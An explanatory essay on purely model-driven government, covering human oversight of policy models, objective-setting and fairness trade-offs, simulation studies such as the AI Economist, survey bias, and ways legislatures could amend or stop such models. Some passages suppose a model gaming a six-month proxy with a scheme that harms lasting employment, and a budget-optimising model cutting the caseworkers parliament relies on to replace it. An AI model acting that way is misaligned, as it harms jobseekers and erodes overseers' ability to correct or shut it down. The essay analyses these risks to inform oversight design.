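# Purely model-driven government: consent, coercion and accountability when data models make policy

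## What a purely model-driven government would be

A purely model-driven government is one in which models trained on data choose, apply and revise public policy without human decisions. A model here is a computer program that uses past records to predict things such as how many people will find work, which tax returns are false, or how fast an infection will spread. Governments already use such predictions, but an official normally decides whether to turn them into orders that people must obey.

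No country is governed this way, but partial versions exist. The pure case makes it easier to see questions that the partial versions tend to obscure. Would such a government have to force people to take part? Could it justify harming people by what its models learn from the harm? Could its rule be legitimate if no person is accountable for it?

### Once round the loop

Suppose a country has one million jobseekers and two schemes for helping them. Scheme A gets 50% of its participants into work and scheme B gets 60%, but nobody in the government knows either figure at the start. If everyone goes on A, 500,000 people find work, compared with 600,000 if everyone goes on B. Finding out which scheme is better could therefore put up to 100,000 more people in work.

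The loop begins with an objective, a quantity the model must maximise or minimise. Suppose it is the number of jobseekers in work six months after they join a scheme. The model uses data on people's ages, qualifications, work histories and benefit payments, and on the results of earlier schemes, to estimate what share of people each scheme would get into work. It then selects the scheme with the higher share. Other software sends out the letters, records who turns up, and stops the benefit of anyone who doesn't. Six months later, the model corrects its estimates using the new employment records, and the loop starts again.

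Suppose the early data are poor, and the model starts with estimates of 55% for A and 52% for B. It puts everyone on A and predicts that 550,000 people will find work, but only 500,000 do. The estimate for A falls to 50%, below B's, so the model puts the next million jobseekers on B. Of these, 600,000 find work, and the estimate for B rises to 60%. Two rounds have corrected the mistake, but in the first, 100,000 fewer people found work than would have under B. The correction also depended on luck, because if the first estimate for B had been 45%, the model would have stayed with A indefinitely. Nothing in the records of A's participants would have shown that B was better.

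Choosing, applying and revising are separate jobs. In the example, choosing means making B the rule for everybody. Applying means ordering a particular woman to attend on Tuesday and stopping her benefit if she stays at home. Revising means dropping B when its results turn bad. A government could hand any one of these jobs to software and keep the rest. Using software to apply a rule that a parliament debated and wrote is a much smaller change than using it to write the next rule, even if the letters people receive look the same.

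### A person in, on or out of the loop

The usual labels for human involvement come from the debate over military drones. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* applies them to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, algorithms select taxpayers for auditing only when an official asks. With a human on the loop, the system runs on its own, continuously sorting incoming data, finding important patterns, and issuing recommendations, arrest warrants or even court summonses, which human agents may follow or ignore. With humans out of the loop, machines handle the whole process.

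The tax example doesn't fit the labels neatly. An officer who has to carry out each warrant, and can decline to, is close to approving it, so many people would say she is in the loop. A clearer test is what happens when the person does nothing. If she is in the loop, a decision to stop a benefit needs her approval, so the benefit continues. If she is on the loop, she can only override the decision, so the benefit stops. If she is out of the loop, she has no part in the decision, so doing nothing has no effect on it. In a purely model-driven government, people are out of the loop for choosing, applying and revising alike.

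Having an official in the loop may also achieve very little. Some systems use factors that people can explain in ordinary language, but others use factors too complex for anyone to follow. Danaher points out that officials may be badly equipped to second-guess a judgment they cannot interpret, even if they have formal power over it.

The wider term for this is algocracy, which Danaher takes from the sociologist A. Aneesh. Aneesh used it for organisations in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do, as prices do in a market and laws and regulations do in a bureaucracy. In Danaher's version, the algorithms collect and organise the data behind public decisions, and so shape how officials deal with the data, with one another and with the public. The term therefore also covers governments that are only partly model-driven. For example, a tax office is already somewhat algocratic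 if its human auditors open only the files that software ranks highest.

### Neighbouring ideas

A government can put nearly everything online without using a model to choose any policy. Federal bodies in the United Arab Emirates completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year through 1,633 services, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026). Those figures measure how people file forms and pay fees, and ministers and civil servants could have written every rule behind the forms.

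Rule by human experts, or epistocracy, is more similar to model-driven government. Its supporters want to give power to the people who know most about which policies work, and Danaher notes that someone might favour algorithms for the same reason. But a committee of labour economists that picks scheme B is made up of people who can disagree in public, change their minds after meeting participants, or resign, and a court can summon them.

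Danaher also sets aside the scenario in which computers seize control of government and use its power to serve their own needs. A parliament could create a purely model-driven government by an ordinary vote, and the model in charge could be as simple as the two percentages in the jobseeker example.

### Coercion, consent, legitimacy and accountability

Coercion means making people comply by force, or by the threat of a penalty or a lost entitlement. A government coerces a jobseeker when it tells her to attend scheme B or lose her benefit, even if B is good for her. "Compulsory participation" can mean that the government forces her to supply data, or that it forces her to live under the policy the model assigns. It could do the second without the first by training the model only on volunteers' records, leaving hers out, and still using the benefit office's address list to send her a letter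 requiring her to attend on Tuesday.

Consent is a person's agreement to be governed or experimented on. It is express if she is asked and agrees, for example by signing a form. The government can also claim consent without asking her. This consent is tacit if the government infers it from her conduct, such as taking the fact that she stayed on the register as acceptance of the terms, and hypothetical if the claim is only that a reasonable person would agree.

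Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce binding decisions. It differs from popularity, since most jobseekers might be content with a scheme that the government had no right to impose. Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms that people cannot follow threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even where the results are good.

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A minister is accountable to a parliament that can remove her, and an agency is accountable to a court that can annul its orders. A published log of a model's calculations would provide some explanation, but it would not give a parliament anyone to question or remove. This is true even in Albania, where the government has given an AI system the title of minister.

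### Earlier plans

The ambition to govern by feedback predates the models. In 1962 Alexander Kharkevich, who directed an institute for information transmission in Moscow, published an article proposing a computer network that would process information and control the Soviet economy. His proposal is part of the history of the plan known as OGAS. The idea worried American officials. Arthur Schlesinger, the historian who advised President Kennedy, warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might run whole complexes of industries by closed-loop control, using computers that taught themselves. This is very nearly the loop described above, applied to factories instead of jobseekers, but the Soviet state never built the full network.

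Chile's Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 to 1973 under President Salvador Allende, got further in practice because it was less ambitious. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, designed it to support decisions about the national economy. It gave people information and left the decisions to them, although it is sometimes remembered as a computer that ran the country. In 1972, when a strike by forty thousand truck drivers paralysed transport, the government used parts of the system to get traffic moving again.

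Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, popularised the phrase "algorithmic regulation" in 2013. He proposed that laws should set goals, rights and limits, while the detailed regulations under them should be updated constantly, as programmers update code, until they deliver the outcomes the law names. In his taxi example, passengers rate drivers, badly rated drivers lose their place, and the service improves without an inspector. O'Reilly's proposal leaves the choice of goals to legislators but automates part of the revision of regulations, so it is closer to a purely model-driven government than Cybersyn was.

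### How near governments have come

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plans on paper. On 14 April 2025, its Cabinet formalised a framework for AI-assisted lawmaking and established a federal office to oversee it, according to Mondaq's *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*. AI would draft new laws and review existing ones. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* took this to mean that the country wanted AI "in the driver's seat of legislation".

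A UAE government white paper of January 2026 described the design in more detail. Its centrepiece is a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's body of regulation, according to *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) by the state news agency WAM. The twin would monitor changes, propose amendments, simulate their effects on the economy and society, and connect to the enforcement and court systems. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* adds that the system would track each new law against defined metrics so that policymakers could adjust the law afterwards.

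Most of the loop is present, including data, prediction, a proposed policy, recorded outcomes and revision, but people still decide whether to adopt the policy. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, reads the white paper as keeping an authorised human in command at every critical point from data to decision. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, made the same point at Davos, as WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports: "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human."

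In November 2026, nineteen months after the Cabinet decision, Al Hammadi described the legislative system as still in development. According to the Arabic report of her speech, Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the government hopes to release it to public bodies, legislators and lawyers in the following year, and to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70%, with specialists reviewing the drafts. She also gave the example of an AI agent that processes and issues a trade licence without a clerk. The applicant, she said, should be able to find out which body is responsible and to object to a wrong or biased decision. Such an agent would apply a rule chosen by others, but it would do so on its own. The government aims for a 50% shift towards such self-executing AI in its work within two years.

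On 2 September 2026, the UAE Cabinet approved the launch and use of its own AI adviser. Al Amir reports that it consists of 32 specialised assistants, which are to analyse policies and legislation, recommend courses of action and follow up on how ministers carry out decisions. Faster and more accurate decisions are so far only the prime minister's stated goal. In late November, the UAE unveiled FedAI, a platform that The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) connects with a plan to spread AI across government services.

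In the United States, the best-documented uses are more modest. A federal agency that wants to make a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the significant ones, which can number in the thousands. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments and detect their sentiment. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest of Bloomberg reporting, describes both cases, relying on the department's own AI use plans for the Transportation case. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has gone further and reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents.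 Because this is the Treasury's own report, it is stronger evidence that the tool exists than of how the Treasury has used it.

There is less evidence of AI writing whole rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff, the presenter claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. When he typed in keywords, Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking but seemed to lack the regulatory text. The department's general counsel wanted drafts in 20 minutes and told colleagues, "We want good enough." By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, still unpublished, according to a staff member briefed on it. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the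 way, and one called it marketing.

Larger claims came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk ran until May 2025. According to its leaked presentation, a tool would analyse 200,000 federal regulations and select those the law no longer required, and the government could then eliminate 100,000 of them after some staff feedback. News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* records these figures, along with the claim that the housing department had already used the tool for decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections. Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* repeats the presentation's claim that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. DOGE was promoting its own tool with these figures, and "decisions"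 could mean anything from repealing a section to listing it in a spreadsheet.

Housing department records published by FedScoop (2026) show how one such tool is meant to work. Software groups the arguments in the public comments. Lawyers review the groups and make the decisive choice of which arguments to use in the final rule. A few minutes later, they receive a complete draft of the rule by email to edit. The campaign group Public Citizen describes SweetREX, a tool developed by a DOGE associate that could handle each step from finding a regulation to cut to drafting the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. It was still in development in August 2025. If an agency skipped that approval, the software would handle most of the process from choosing a policy to writing it down. Its criteria would still come from the president's orders, however, and the description does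 not mention it learning from what happens after a repeal.

American law gives officials a strong reason to check what models write. The Administrative Procedure Act requires reasoned decision-making, and former officials quoted in the SEJ digest warn that courts may overturn actions in which AI played a part. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar worry that such decisions will be harder to explain and defend. Ascher wants to limit the amount of text that models produce to what staff can check, and views any plan to automate most of a rulemaking task with "extreme skepticism". Even sorting comments, the modest use that agencies have adopted, may exceed that limit, since an official may have no way to confirm that a summary of several thousand comments is complete without reading the comments themselves.

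## Who sets the model's goal, and who can change it

The model in the jobseeker example chose scheme B, which got 60% of people into work, compared with 50% for scheme A. Those figures are averages over a million people, so scheme B could still be worse than scheme A for some groups.

Suppose 900,000 of the jobseekers belong to a majority and 100,000 to a disadvantaged minority, such as people with a long-term illness. Scheme A gets 50% of each group into work. Scheme B gets 62% of the majority into work but only 42% of the minority. Suppose also that these figures are exactly right, so more data could not improve them.

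| Policy | Majority in work | Minority in work | Total in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on A | 450,000 (50%) | 50,000 (50%) | 500,000 |
| Everyone on B | 558,000 (62%) | 42,000 (42%) | 600,000 |
| Majority on B, minority on A | 558,000 (62%) | 50,000 (50%) | 608,000 |

If one scheme must serve everyone, a model set to maximise the total number of jobs selects B, while a model set to maximise the employment rate of the worse-off group selects A. Compared with A, B gives the majority 108,000 more jobs and the minority 8,000 fewer. The government could compromise by counting each minority job as worth several majority jobs, but someone would have to decide how many. The model would then select B if the number is below 13.5 and A if it is above. Employment records can provide the job figures but not this weight, which expresses how much more it matters when a disadvantaged person misses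 out on work.

The government could avoid this trade-off by putting the majority on B and the minority on A. Then 608,000 people would find work, and each group would get the scheme that suits it better. The model that maximises total jobs would select this option. The model that maximises the worse-off group's rate would rank it level with putting everyone on A, since that rate is 50% either way. People could then dispute whether the government may assign someone to a scheme because of the group they belong to. If the minority consists of people with a long-term illness, this looks like ordinary tailoring of a service. If it is an ethnic group, many people would call it discrimination, although the figures are the same. A minority jobseeker who would have done well on B could also complain that the office turned her away because of other people's results.

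Some objectives would rule out the split even where the law allows it. Suppose the model must maximise total jobs multiplied by equality, where equality is the worse-off group's employment rate divided by the better-off group's. Putting everyone on A scores 500,000 × 1, or 500,000. The split scores 608,000 × 50/62, or about 490,000. The model would therefore keep everyone on A. The majority would have 108,000 fewer jobs than under the split, and no more minority jobseekers would find work. Philosophers call this levelling down. A legislator who voted for "jobs and equality" might not have foreseen this result.

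A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, software that gives American defendants awaiting trial a risk score. McQuillan (2018), in *People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning*, recounts how its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because white and black defendants with a score of seven reoffended at nearly the same rate (60% and 61%). ProPublica called it unfair because, among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated 42% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 22% of white defendants.

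Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose a score flags 500 of 1,000 people in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, 60% of the people it flags and 20% of the rest reoffend. The score wrongly flags a third of the first group's non-reoffenders but only a ninth of the second's. When two groups have different reoffending rates, an imperfect score can't be fair in both senses. McQuillan concludes that people have to settle such trade-offs by discussing values.

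Even if the model selected its own objective, someone would still have to choose the standard for ranking the candidates, and that standard would itself be an objective. It might be, for example, how satisfied citizens report being with their lives under each candidate.

### A tax system learned in simulation

One option is for designers to write the objective down. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) did this for income tax, and a second paper of the same name (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) developed the work further. The system learned in a simulated world and never ran a real tax office. In the simulation, four or ten software agents gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. Agents that earned more per house became builders, and the rest sold them materials.

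At the start of each simulated year, an AI planner set a tax rate for each income bracket. The revenue went back to the agents in equal shares. The planner and the agents both learned by trial and error. The agents were rewarded for more income after tax and less work, and the planner for more "social welfare". Training was unstable because each side kept changing the other's circumstances, so the researchers trained the agents on random taxes before the planner started learning.

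The researchers defined social welfare in two ways. One was an average of the agents' wellbeing, weighted towards those with low incomes. The other was productivity multiplied by equality, much like the formula that produced levelling down above. The main benchmark was the economist Emmanuel Saez's 2001 formula for the best tax rates in a simplified economy. With four agents, the planner beat it by over 8% on the first definition and over 12% on the second. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%.

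The ranking of the older tax systems depended on the objective. The Saez formula always beat a simplified version of the US federal income tax on weighted wellbeing. When the measure was equality multiplied by productivity, the federal schedule often did better, especially with ten agents. The agents and the economy were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came entirely from the definition of welfare.

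These results offer little guidance on what a real country should do. The 2020 paper reported a 16% advantage over the Saez formula in simulation, but when human participants played the game online, the learned policy's balance of equality and productivity was only similar to the formula's, though it scored higher on weighted wellbeing. Zheng and colleagues said the system was not ready for real policy and that they could give no intuitive explanation of the tax schedules it learned.

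A legislature might also have refused those schedules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, points out that the planner set marginal rates (the tax on each extra coin earned) above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. Such rates don't necessarily make the poor poorer, since everyone receives an equal share of the revenue, but the reviewers doubted that voters would accept them.

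Later systems have more realistic citizens, but people still supply the objective. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for 100 simulated people with individual personas, using US tax brackets. The simulation reproduced a familiar political problem, a majority exploiting everyone else, and the paper warns that someone could misuse the system to design policies favouring selected groups. *TaxAgent* (2025) claims that its language-model tax planner increases equality without much loss of productivity. The planner in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) infers people's hidden traits from their behaviour, but its goal is still to maximise the sum of everyone's returns. If it had to choose a single scheme for all the jobseekers, a planner with that goal would choose B.

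According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the ranking of the AI Economist's taxes still depends on the chosen definition of welfare and on the assumption that people can respond only with the actions listed in the simulation. Real taxpayers can emigrate or work for cash, which the simulated house-builders could not do.

### A rule trained to win votes

The other way is to let the people affected express a preference and train the model to satisfy it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this at DeepMind with an investment game for four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule then divided the fund among them. After playing under two rules,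 they voted on which to use again.

The AI's rule paid people according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so a poor player who gave 2 coins out of 2 did well. Anyone who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. The rule won 66.2% of votes against an equal split, and 60.8% against a rule that paid people in proportion to the coins they put in. It won only 54.5% against a rule that also took account of what each player could afford, with no reliable difference where starting wealth was most unequal. Against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote, it won 62.4%.

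The researchers trained the rule on simulated votes and tested it in live ones. For the training, they built virtual players that imitated earlier participants, and assumed that each would tend to vote for whichever rule had paid it more relative to its starting coins. The objective was therefore a prediction of how people would vote, based on what they had earned.

Koster and colleagues argue that this approach relieves researchers of the burden of choosing an objective for each problem. It removes only part of that burden, because the researchers still decided who could vote, that every vote counted equally, and that the majority would win. If the jobseekers chose one scheme for everyone by the same method, and each voted for the scheme that worked better for their group, B would win by 900,000 votes to 100,000. The researchers acknowledge this "tyranny of the majority", but consider it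 less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one. Among the jobseekers, the disadvantaged are outnumbered nine to one. The researchers suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, much as the law protects them, but someone would then have to decide how strong to make it.

Tacchetti and colleagues add that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. They hope that language models might help people reach agreement by talking. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes experiments along these lines. Representatives send messages to an AI agent, which must draft a policy that "reflects what the representatives said" and divide 100% of a budget between priorities. This is close to having a model write the weights in an objective. But the instruction doesn't define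 "reflects", and an average of the representatives' wishes, the majority's wish and a compromise that nobody hates could produce three different budgets.

### When the measure stops tracking the goal

Even a goal that everyone accepts has to be expressed as something a computer can count. Parliament wants jobseekers to have lasting jobs but can't wait ten years to find out whether they do, so the jobseeker model counts people in work six months after joining a scheme. This count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Proxy failure happens when a measure stops tracking the real aim once someone starts optimising it.

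Suppose a third scheme, C, pays employers to take people on for seven months. After six months, 70% of its participants are in work, but after a year only 35% are, compared with 60% and 55% for B. The model moves everyone to C and records 700,000 successes instead of 600,000, while the number in work after a year falls from 550,000 to 350,000. C scores best in each new round of six-month data. Employment at six months was a reasonable proxy while nobody was optimising it, since most people with a job at that point kept it, but optimising it led the model to choose the one scheme for which this wasn't true.

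Koster and colleagues saw something similar in their investment game. They trained a second rule on virtual players that rationally maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. Where starting wealth was unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and everyone was worse off. The training had exploited differences between the rational players and real ones. Overall, 57.2% of the 736 participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of people.

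People can also change their behaviour to suit the measure. In the AI Economist's simulation, high earners learned to move income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates. The planner still beat the other tax systems, so gaming doesn't always ruin a policy, but the planner had adjusted to agents that could game it in only a few ways. Records can be misleading even if nobody is gaming them. The COMPAS dispute concerned re-arrests, and McQuillan notes that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may have led to more re-arrests there. He also warns that acting on a prediction changes the next round of data. If police patrol wherever a model predicts crime, they will make more arrests there, and the prediction will look more accurate than it was.

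Adding measures helps, but each needs a weight, and choosing the weights raises the original problem again. A simpler safeguard is to withhold one measure from the model. If an independent statistics office recorded employment after a year and never used it to train the model, scheme C would look bad within months of its apparent success, though someone would still need the power to act on that finding.

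### Changing the goal or stopping the model

A legislature can amend the model's objective or repeal the law that put the model in charge, but it would struggle to notice that it should. If ministers judge the model by its own six-month figures, they will think scheme C is a success. The legislature also answers mainly to the majority, so it may have little reason to look at the minority's 42%. Requiring the government to explain its decisions could reveal such figures, and citizens could force a decision by withholding their cooperation, but neither would supply a new objective.

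An ordinary law stays in force until someone repeals it, so the model can keep running just because parliament is distracted. Inaction is safer if the law expires after three years, because the model then stops unless parliament renews it. Supporters have to make the case for renewal, and parliament has a fixed occasion to ask whether six-month employment is still the right thing to count.

This works only if the government can manage without the model. If the ministry has dismissed its caseworkers, nobody can assign a million people to schemes or check their benefits when the law lapses, so parliament will renew it regardless of the model's results. The ministry could avoid this by having caseworkers continue to handle 50,000 cases a year. They would keep their skills, and parliament could compare their results with the model's. But if the model also controlled the budget and its objective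 was jobs per pound spent, it might well cut these caseworkers, because they would look expensive in every year that parliament didn't need them. The law would have to put their funding beyond the model's control.

McQuillan would give more power to the people models affect. He proposes people's councils, face-to-face assemblies in which everyone has an equal say, modelled on the popular assemblies of ancient Athens. Councils dealing with similar matters, such as borders or social care, would form regional councils by sending deputies they could recall. His precedents include patients' councils, which people using mental health services created so that their accounts would count alongside those of psychiatrists.

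Such a council might notice a bad objective early, because jobseekers whose seven-month placements had just ended would know what was wrong with scheme C before the annual statistics appeared. But McQuillan calls the proposal speculative, and it doesn't establish what would happen if a ministry ignored a council. His other main precedent illustrates this weakness. In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan for the company to replace weapons with socially useful products, including heat pumps, solar cells and wind turbines. Management rejected the plan, although many of its ideas later became mainstream. A council could stop a model only if the law gave it a veto or obliged parliament to vote on its objections. Its membership would matter too, because in an assembly of all jobseekers the minority would again be outnumbered nine to one.

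### Could elected bodies set the goal and leave the rest to the model?

One possible solution is a division of labour in which elected representatives choose the objective, set its weights and review it every few years, and the model finds the best way to achieve it. O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation is a version of this idea. Supporters could argue that parliaments already pass broad laws and leave agencies to work out the details, and that few legislators could outdo a good model at predicting which training scheme will work.

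The reply deals with part of the problem. A parliament that chose a weight of 5 for minority jobs would have openly made a judgement that might otherwise have been left to programmers. But parliaments often pass laws because the wording is vague enough for opponents to agree on. "Help people into lasting work, with particular regard to the disadvantaged" could win a majority that would collapse if members had to choose between 5 and 15. If members leave the number out, whoever turns the law into code will choose it, and so decide whether a million people go on A or B.

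Legislators also care about how the model reaches the goal. A parliament that had approved "equality times productivity" could still refuse an 80% marginal rate on low earners. It could forbid that rate in advance only if someone had thought of it, and the purpose of using a model is to find options people haven't thought of. Levelling down is also easier to reject when it appears than to foresee from a formula.

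*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on how people react to being told only the goal. In the experiment, an AI planner shared out a common pool among four players, who could keep what they received or return some of it to make the pool grow. This time the researchers replaced votes with an explicit objective, the total amount that players kept over the whole game. In the first test, the planner scored about 150% higher than the best of three hand-designed rules. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a simple imitation, which shared the pool almost equally when it was full and favoured those who had returned most when it was low.

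A retrained planner, whose stated goal was to make everyone as much money as possible, later earned players more in total than this simple rule. But the simple rule shared the money more equally, and players rated it as fairer and easier to understand and were more willing to play under it again. Players under the simple rule had read an explanation of how it worked, whereas those under the planner had read only its goal. The experiment therefore can't show whether players valued the explanation or the more equal shares.

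In their 2022 paper, Koster and colleagues rejected "AI government" and wanted AI to help develop policies while elected representatives kept control of putting them into practice. In the jobseeker case, parliament would see the three rows of the table, including the 42%, before anyone received a letter. It could then choose the split, or reject all three and ask for another scheme. Reviewing the model's proposals in this way answers the objection about unforeseen means better than setting the goal in advance does, but it puts a human decision between the data and the policy, so the government would no longer be purely model-driven.

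## Whether the model needs everyone's data

The jobseeker model needs records of how people fared on each scheme, whoever sets its objective. If supplying those records were voluntary, the people who did so might differ from those who didn't. For example, people who found a job on scheme A might be more likely to report back than people still out of work, and the model would then overrate scheme A. A government could use this problem to justify forcing everyone to supply data, so it matters how large the error would be.

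### How much the missing people matter

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, split the error of an average into three parts. If a population has N people and n of them supply data, then:

error = correlation × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation

The error is the average among the people who supplied data, minus the true average for everybody. The correlation is between supplying data and the outcome. It is zero if people who found work are as likely to supply data as people who didn't, positive if they are more likely, and negative if they are less likely. The square root is zero when nobody is missing and grows as more people stay away. The standard deviation measures how much outcomes vary among people. For a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job, it can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when exactly half the people have one. The formula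 is exact as long as the records are true.

Suppose one million people have been on scheme A, 500,000 of them are in work, and 800,000 of the million agree to supply data. The square root is √(200,000/800,000), or 0.5, and the standard deviation is also 0.5. If we assume the correlation is 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points. The model would estimate that 51.25% of people are in work, when the true figure is 50%.

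A small difference in response rates is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. In this example, 82% of people in work supplied data, compared with 78% of people out of work.

A simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, would typically be wrong by 1.25 points if it contained 1,600 people. The 800,000 volunteers are therefore worth about as much as 1,600 people chosen by lottery. Increasing the population doesn't help, because only the share of people who take part matters. With 80 million volunteers out of 100 million, the equivalent random sample would still be about 1,600. Keeping the correlation at 0.05 and half the people in work gives these results for other shares:

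| Share supplying data | Error in percentage points | Random sample of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.3 | 133 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 400 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1,600 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 7,600 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 39,600 |

The usual margin of error would hide the problem. For 800,000 records, the standard calculation gives 51.25% plus or minus about 0.1 points, a narrow range that doesn't contain the true figure. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Studying the volunteers' records wouldn't reveal the correlation either, because everyone in them took part. Statisticians can calculate it only if they know the true answer from another source. Meng did this after the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and supporting Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, an estimate based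 on answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

Whether an error of 1.25 points matters depends on the decision. Scheme B beats scheme A by 10 points overall, so the model would still choose B using only the volunteers' data. If both schemes' figures were too high by the same amount, the gap between them wouldn't change. But suppose B's true rate were only 52%, and people who did well on B were slightly less willing to report it. The data could then show 51.25% for A and 50.75% for B. The model would put a million people on the worse scheme, and 20,000 fewer of them would find work.

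### Compelling a sample instead of everyone

A government worried about this could draw 10,000 names at random and require only those people to answer. The estimate would typically be off by 0.5 points, less than half the error from the 800,000 volunteers, and the government would leave 99% of the population alone. It could also gauge the likely size of the error, which it can't do with volunteers.

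Canada already compels a sample of households to provide data. One household in four received the long census form in 2026, and completing the census is a legal obligation, according to Statistics Canada's *2026 Census* (2026). The agency's *Frequently asked questions* page adds that refusing carries penalties. Canada uses this power sparingly. Hamel and Laniel note that the Labour Force Survey is the only other compulsory household survey.

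Small groups are the main difficulty. A random sample of 1,600 would include about 160 people from a minority that makes up 10% of the population, and an estimate for them would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The minority in the jobseeker example did 8 points worse on scheme B than on scheme A. If 80 of the 160 had been on each scheme, the margin of error on the difference between the schemes would be about 15 points, so the sample could easily miss B's harm to the minority.

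The government could fix this by also compelling 1,600 people from the minority to provide their data. This works for one minority, but a government has hundreds of groups and places to consider. In a town with 2,000 jobseekers, matching the accuracy of the national sample would take about 890 of them, nearly half. As the model tailors its policies to smaller groups, the government would have to compel a larger share of the population, approaching everyone.

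When a model makes decisions about individuals, a sample may not be enough. It can show that people with a long-term illness do better on scheme A, but not whether a particular woman is ill, so the model needs her data to take her illness into account. Even so, the benefit office could wait to ask her until it has to make the decision, and offer her whichever scheme works better on average if she prefers not to answer. She would then have a real choice about supplying data, even if she had none about accepting the scheme. If refusing to answer meant losing the benefit, the office would be coercing her.

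### Large surveys that went wrong

COVID-19 vaccination records gave statisticians a rare chance to check voluntary surveys against an official count. In the first months of 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week from American adults, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey about 75,000 a round. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys' estimates with records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By May, the Facebook survey's figure for adults with at least one dose was 17 percentage points too high, and Household Pulse's was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos poll, with about 1,000 responses a round, was off by 4.2 points. At one point in April, a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as accurate as the Facebook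 survey.

Meng's formula helps to explain this error. Only about one American adult in a thousand answered the Facebook survey in a given week, so the square root in the formula is about 32. A correlation of just over 0.01 then produces an error of 17 points. The correlation in the jobseeker example was nearly five times as large, but the error was only 1.25 points because 80% of people took part. The vaccine surveys are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if most of the population volunteered.

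Part of the bias came from education. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook data underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and that the survey's designers didn't adjust for education or race. But Household Pulse adjusted for both and was still off by 14 points, so these two adjustments alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers, agrees that big surveys are no panacea. But it argues that the correlation leaves out kinds of error other than sampling bias, and that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose. In particular, the correlation doesn't help in judging how well a survey tracks trends. That is a reasonable point about surveys in general, but the Facebook survey's error on vaccination grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated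 the trend as well as the level.

Surveys in India and Germany had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that an Indian survey with a typical sample of 25,000 overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while one with a typical sample of 2,700 was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys in Germany and found a median error of 9.8 points. Of the 29 that were significantly wrong, 24 were too high and five too low, so a government couldn't correct such surveys by subtracting a standard amount.

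None of this shows that a government must compel people to answer. The Axios-Ipsos poll also relied on people who agreed to take part, but it was the most accurate of the three American surveys because Ipsos chose more carefully whom to ask. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses, and supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

### What compulsion adds

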